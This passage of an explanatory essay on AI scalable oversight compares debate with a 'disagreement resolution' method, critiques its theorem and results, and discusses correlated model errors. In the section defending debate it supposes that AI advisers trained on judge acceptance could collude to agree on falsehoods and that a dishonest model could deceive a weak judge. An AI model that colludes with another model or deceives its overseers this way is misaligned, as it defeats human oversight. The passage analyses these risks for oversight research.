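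The drift between subclaims may have occurred because nothing in the training directly rewarded the prover for keeping its subclaims relevant. Guan and Hou suggest measuring how well each subclaim relates to the claim above it and filtering out the incoherent ones before training.

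## Letting the debaters concede: disagreement resolution

In a recursive debate, Alice can concede an objection but not the answer. Even if Bob convinces her that she is wrong, she has to keep defending her side, and the judge still has to choose between them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues drop this rule in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Their method, **disagreement resolution**, draws on human mediation and double crux. Two advisers who really disagree compare their reasoning, and either may adopt the other's answer.

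### The procedure

1. Two AI models separately answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's case and lists every conflict between the two, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it says whose argument is stronger or calls a tie.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, then restates its reasoning and reports low, medium or high confidence.
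4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until their answers match or they have taken five turns.
5. A weaker judge gives the verdict. In the formal description, the judge reads the whole transcript. The published prompt sets out each adviser's latest answer and reasoning, tells the judge whether they agree, and allows it to overrule them.

Jiang and colleagues call the disputed point a crux, but their term is broader than the one in double crux and covers any premise, step or subquestion on which the two arguments differ. The prompt includes no question about which conflict would change an adviser's answer, so the night bus councillors could list the passenger count alongside the supply of drivers.

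Step 2 could help Alice and Bob discover that one is talking about the quality of jobs and the other about the number of jobs. But the formal rules only let each debater keep their own answer or adopt the other's, so they couldn't report that both were right about different claims.

### Three endings

The advisers can agree on the right answer, agree on a wrong one, or fail to agree. Let T be the probability that they agree on the truth and D the probability that they don't agree. The judge's chance of being right is then roughly

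(1 − ε₁)T + (1 − ε₂)qD.

Here ε₁ is the chance that the judge rejects an agreed answer, and ε₂ is the chance that, when the advisers disagree, the judge picks an answer that neither of them gave. q is the average chance that the judge is right when the advisers disagree and it picks one of their two answers. Cases where the advisers agree on a wrong answer add almost nothing to the judge's accuracy, because the judge would have to overrule them to be right.

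In ordinary debate neither debater can switch answers, so D is 1 and the result depends on q. In disagreement resolution, D may be so small that the judge's ability hardly matters. If D is 4%, replacing a judge who guesses between the two answers with one who always picks correctly improves the result by only about 2 percentage points.

The main theorem is that disagreement resolution does at least as well as debate when the judge is weak enough and the advisers are well calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right. The theorem assumes that a judge with no ability of its own picks between the two answers at random, whatever the debaters write. A defender of debate would reject this assumption, since the point of debate is to break a hard question into pieces that a weak judge can check.

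The part of the theorem about the advisers has a different problem, which is that p has two meanings. The theorem measures calibration by β, the average of (Z − p)², where Z is 1 if the adviser's current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The proof takes each adviser to be wrong at most 4β of the time, so both are right at least 1 − 8β of the time.

- In the proof, p is the probability that the adviser gives to the answer that is in fact correct. An adviser who gives it 0% and picks the other answer gets a perfect β of zero while always being wrong, so the bound fails.
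- In the experiment, p is the adviser's confidence in its own current answer. On this reading the bound holds, provided that confidence never falls below 50%.

Even under the second reading, the theorem doesn't support the method in this experiment, which counted "high" confidence as 75%. An adviser who was always right and always highly confident would have a β of 0.0625, and 1 − 8 × 0.0625 is 50%, no better than a coin flip. The case for the method therefore depends on its results.

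### Results on 620 questions

Jiang and colleagues took questions from three very difficult tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, and kept 620 on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at the start. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. For comparison, the judges also read either debates between the two advisers or five rounds of argument that each adviser had written independently.

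| Share of right answers | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| First answer of the better adviser | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and test, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. But debate was a very weak baseline, since exactly one adviser was right on each question and choosing between their first answers by coin flip would have scored 50%. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, independent advice did better than both debate and disagreement resolution. Always accepting the better adviser's first answer (Claude's in one pair, Kimi's in the other) would have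 beaten every method on average, though a judge would need to know which adviser was better.

The advantage also depended on the judge. The researchers used GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, added GPT-4 as a third judge, and ranked the judges by their unaided performance. The weakest judge did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the other two did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate.

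### Did finding the crux help?

The judge had almost no effect on the outcome. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the advisers agreed in 607 of the 619 completed exchanges, and the judge accepted their answer in 605. The published accuracy figures imply that more than 200 of these accepted answers were wrong.

Any gain therefore had to come from the advisers agreeing on right answers more often than on wrong ones. This would happen if they gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Jiang and colleagues report how often each adviser kept or changed a right or wrong answer, so one can calculate its switching rates.

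| Adviser | Switched when its answer was right | Switched when its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o conceded almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so its concessions are very weak evidence of the truth. Kimi's concessions are much stronger evidence, which fits the results, in which disagreement resolution helped the Kimi pair far more than the GPT-4o pair.

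A test in an appendix makes it less likely that the stronger adviser was simply winning. The researchers discarded questions until the two advisers in each pair were right about equally often at the start, so that always trusting the same one would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations. Its average accuracy was about 54% for GPT-4o and Claude and 64% for GLM and Kimi, so the conversation added information, at least for the second pair.

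The advisers may not have found the crux, however. In an example the researchers chose at random, the task is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and to pick the correct intermediate result. The answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o picked 6 and relied on 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7.

In the first turn, each adviser adopted the other's answer, and in the second they swapped back. In the third, Claude stayed with 3/7 and pointed out that GPT-4o's solution left a 7 unused. This was the crux, but GPT-4o switched to 3/7 in the same turn, before it could read the objection. When the same two models debated the question, Claude objected in the second round that GPT-4o had no solution using all four numbers.

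Nobody scored whether the conflicts the advisers listed were real cruxes, and no ablation removed the list. In the appendices, telling an adviser to seek or resist agreement left the number of right answers between 84 and 86 out of 126. Choosing the most persuasive of several draft arguments moved it only between 84 and 90.

To test the crux step, an experimenter could compare advisers who list their conflicts with advisers who only exchange answers and reasoning. The experimenter could also tell an adviser in the first group that a listed conflict had been resolved against it and see whether its answer changed. Hiding from the judge whether the advisers agreed would also show how much of the judge's verdict came from their reasoning.

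### Agreeing on an error

Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an **agreement trap** and warn that it could make people rely too much on automated results. Their own experiment contains a clear case, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Claude was initially right on 63.6% of the questions and GPT-4o on the rest. After these two advisers had talked, the two judges were right on only 38.6% and 37.5%. Talking had led the advisers to discard the right answer more often than the wrong one.

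Other experiments have found similar failures when models discuss a question to reach a better answer, with no weaker judge supervising them. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports that models often switched from right answers to wrong ones after reading their peers' reasoning. Accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examines 100 failed discussions and attributes 65 to models reinforcing one another's mistakes.

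Advisers may also share an error before they start talking. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models. Using models from different companies helped little, since sharing a company raised the overlap by only about 2 points after accounting for accuracy.

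The overlap was even larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Checking the models' confidence may not reveal such errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers, both with high confidence, though it compared them on only 46 questions.

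The 62.1% figure does not reflect this danger, because the experiment excluded every question on which both advisers started out wrong. In ordinary use, two advisers with the same misconception would agree immediately, leaving no disagreement to resolve.

### What a defender of debate would say

Advisers could also agree on a falsehood because both want the judge to believe it. Jiang and colleagues assume that their advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They write that debate and disagreement resolution are "similarly vulnerable" if a model is fundamentally dishonest.

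A defender of adversarial debate would object that debate rewards each side for exposing the other, so even a dishonest Bob gains by revealing Alice's lie. Two cooperating advisers have no such incentive. If a developer trained them by rewarding answers that the judge accepted, they could learn to agree on whatever the judge was most likely to accept, and GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly everything. The experiment didn't train its models to win or to agree, so it can't settle this.

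Debate also keeps the disagreement visible, which warns the judge that the answer is in doubt. A false agreement removes that warning.

The defender could add that Jiang and colleagues tested only AI judges, whereas Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected far more of their human judges' beliefs than it reversed. A debate can also allow some concession without making agreement the goal. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with the proposed answer, but the judge still had to say whether it was correct.

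However, competition can also contribute to claim conflation. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, had models look for mistakes in other models' work, and found that competing debaters often misled the judge by misinterpreting the task. In one example, a model had to write a maths problem that met certain requirements, and a debater claimed that including the cost of a scooter was unnecessary. A judge who accepts this claim is checking the work against different requirements from those the model was given.

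Competitive debate did up to 15% worse than a single model at finding mistakes. A cooperative version, in which the debaters criticised each other and filled in what the other had missed but didn't have to agree, did up to 4% better. An older method that encouraged models to adopt good points from one another's answers usually did worse than a single model. Chen and colleagues warn that even a strong model can go wrong if it treats a weaker partner's opinions as correct. Their results support cooperative criticism more clearly than they support making agreement the goal.

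### Scientists who settle it with an experiment

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists with opposing views design a study together. Like debaters, they may be arguing about different claims. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* notes that some scientific conflicts are illusions, because researchers use the same word for different things or measure the same thing in different ways.

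In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to help with such a dispute. An earlier article had reported that people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and overestimate it more when the faces belong to an ethnic minority in their own society. In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals* (2022), Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues accepted the first claim, since people also overestimate the share of blue marbles when most are red. They disputed the second, which rested on one experiment with white American observers.

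"People overestimate minorities" could refer to either claim, because a face can be rare in the display, in society or in both. The language models extracted the two camps' competing propositions, organised them to identify the central disagreements, and drafted possible experiments. The scientists then refined these into two preregistered studies. The studies separately varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities, so the scientists could distinguish a general tendency to overestimate rare faces from an effect of social knowledge.

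Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, especially when the faces also belonged to a minority in the participants' own community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

As in disagreement resolution, the two sides had to identify what they disagreed about. But the scientists then collected new evidence on that point, while the AI advisers had only each other's arguments. An adviser that changes its answer may have found a mistake or may have just given in to the other, and the judge can't easily tell which. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their approach with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so we can't tell from their study how much the language models contributed.
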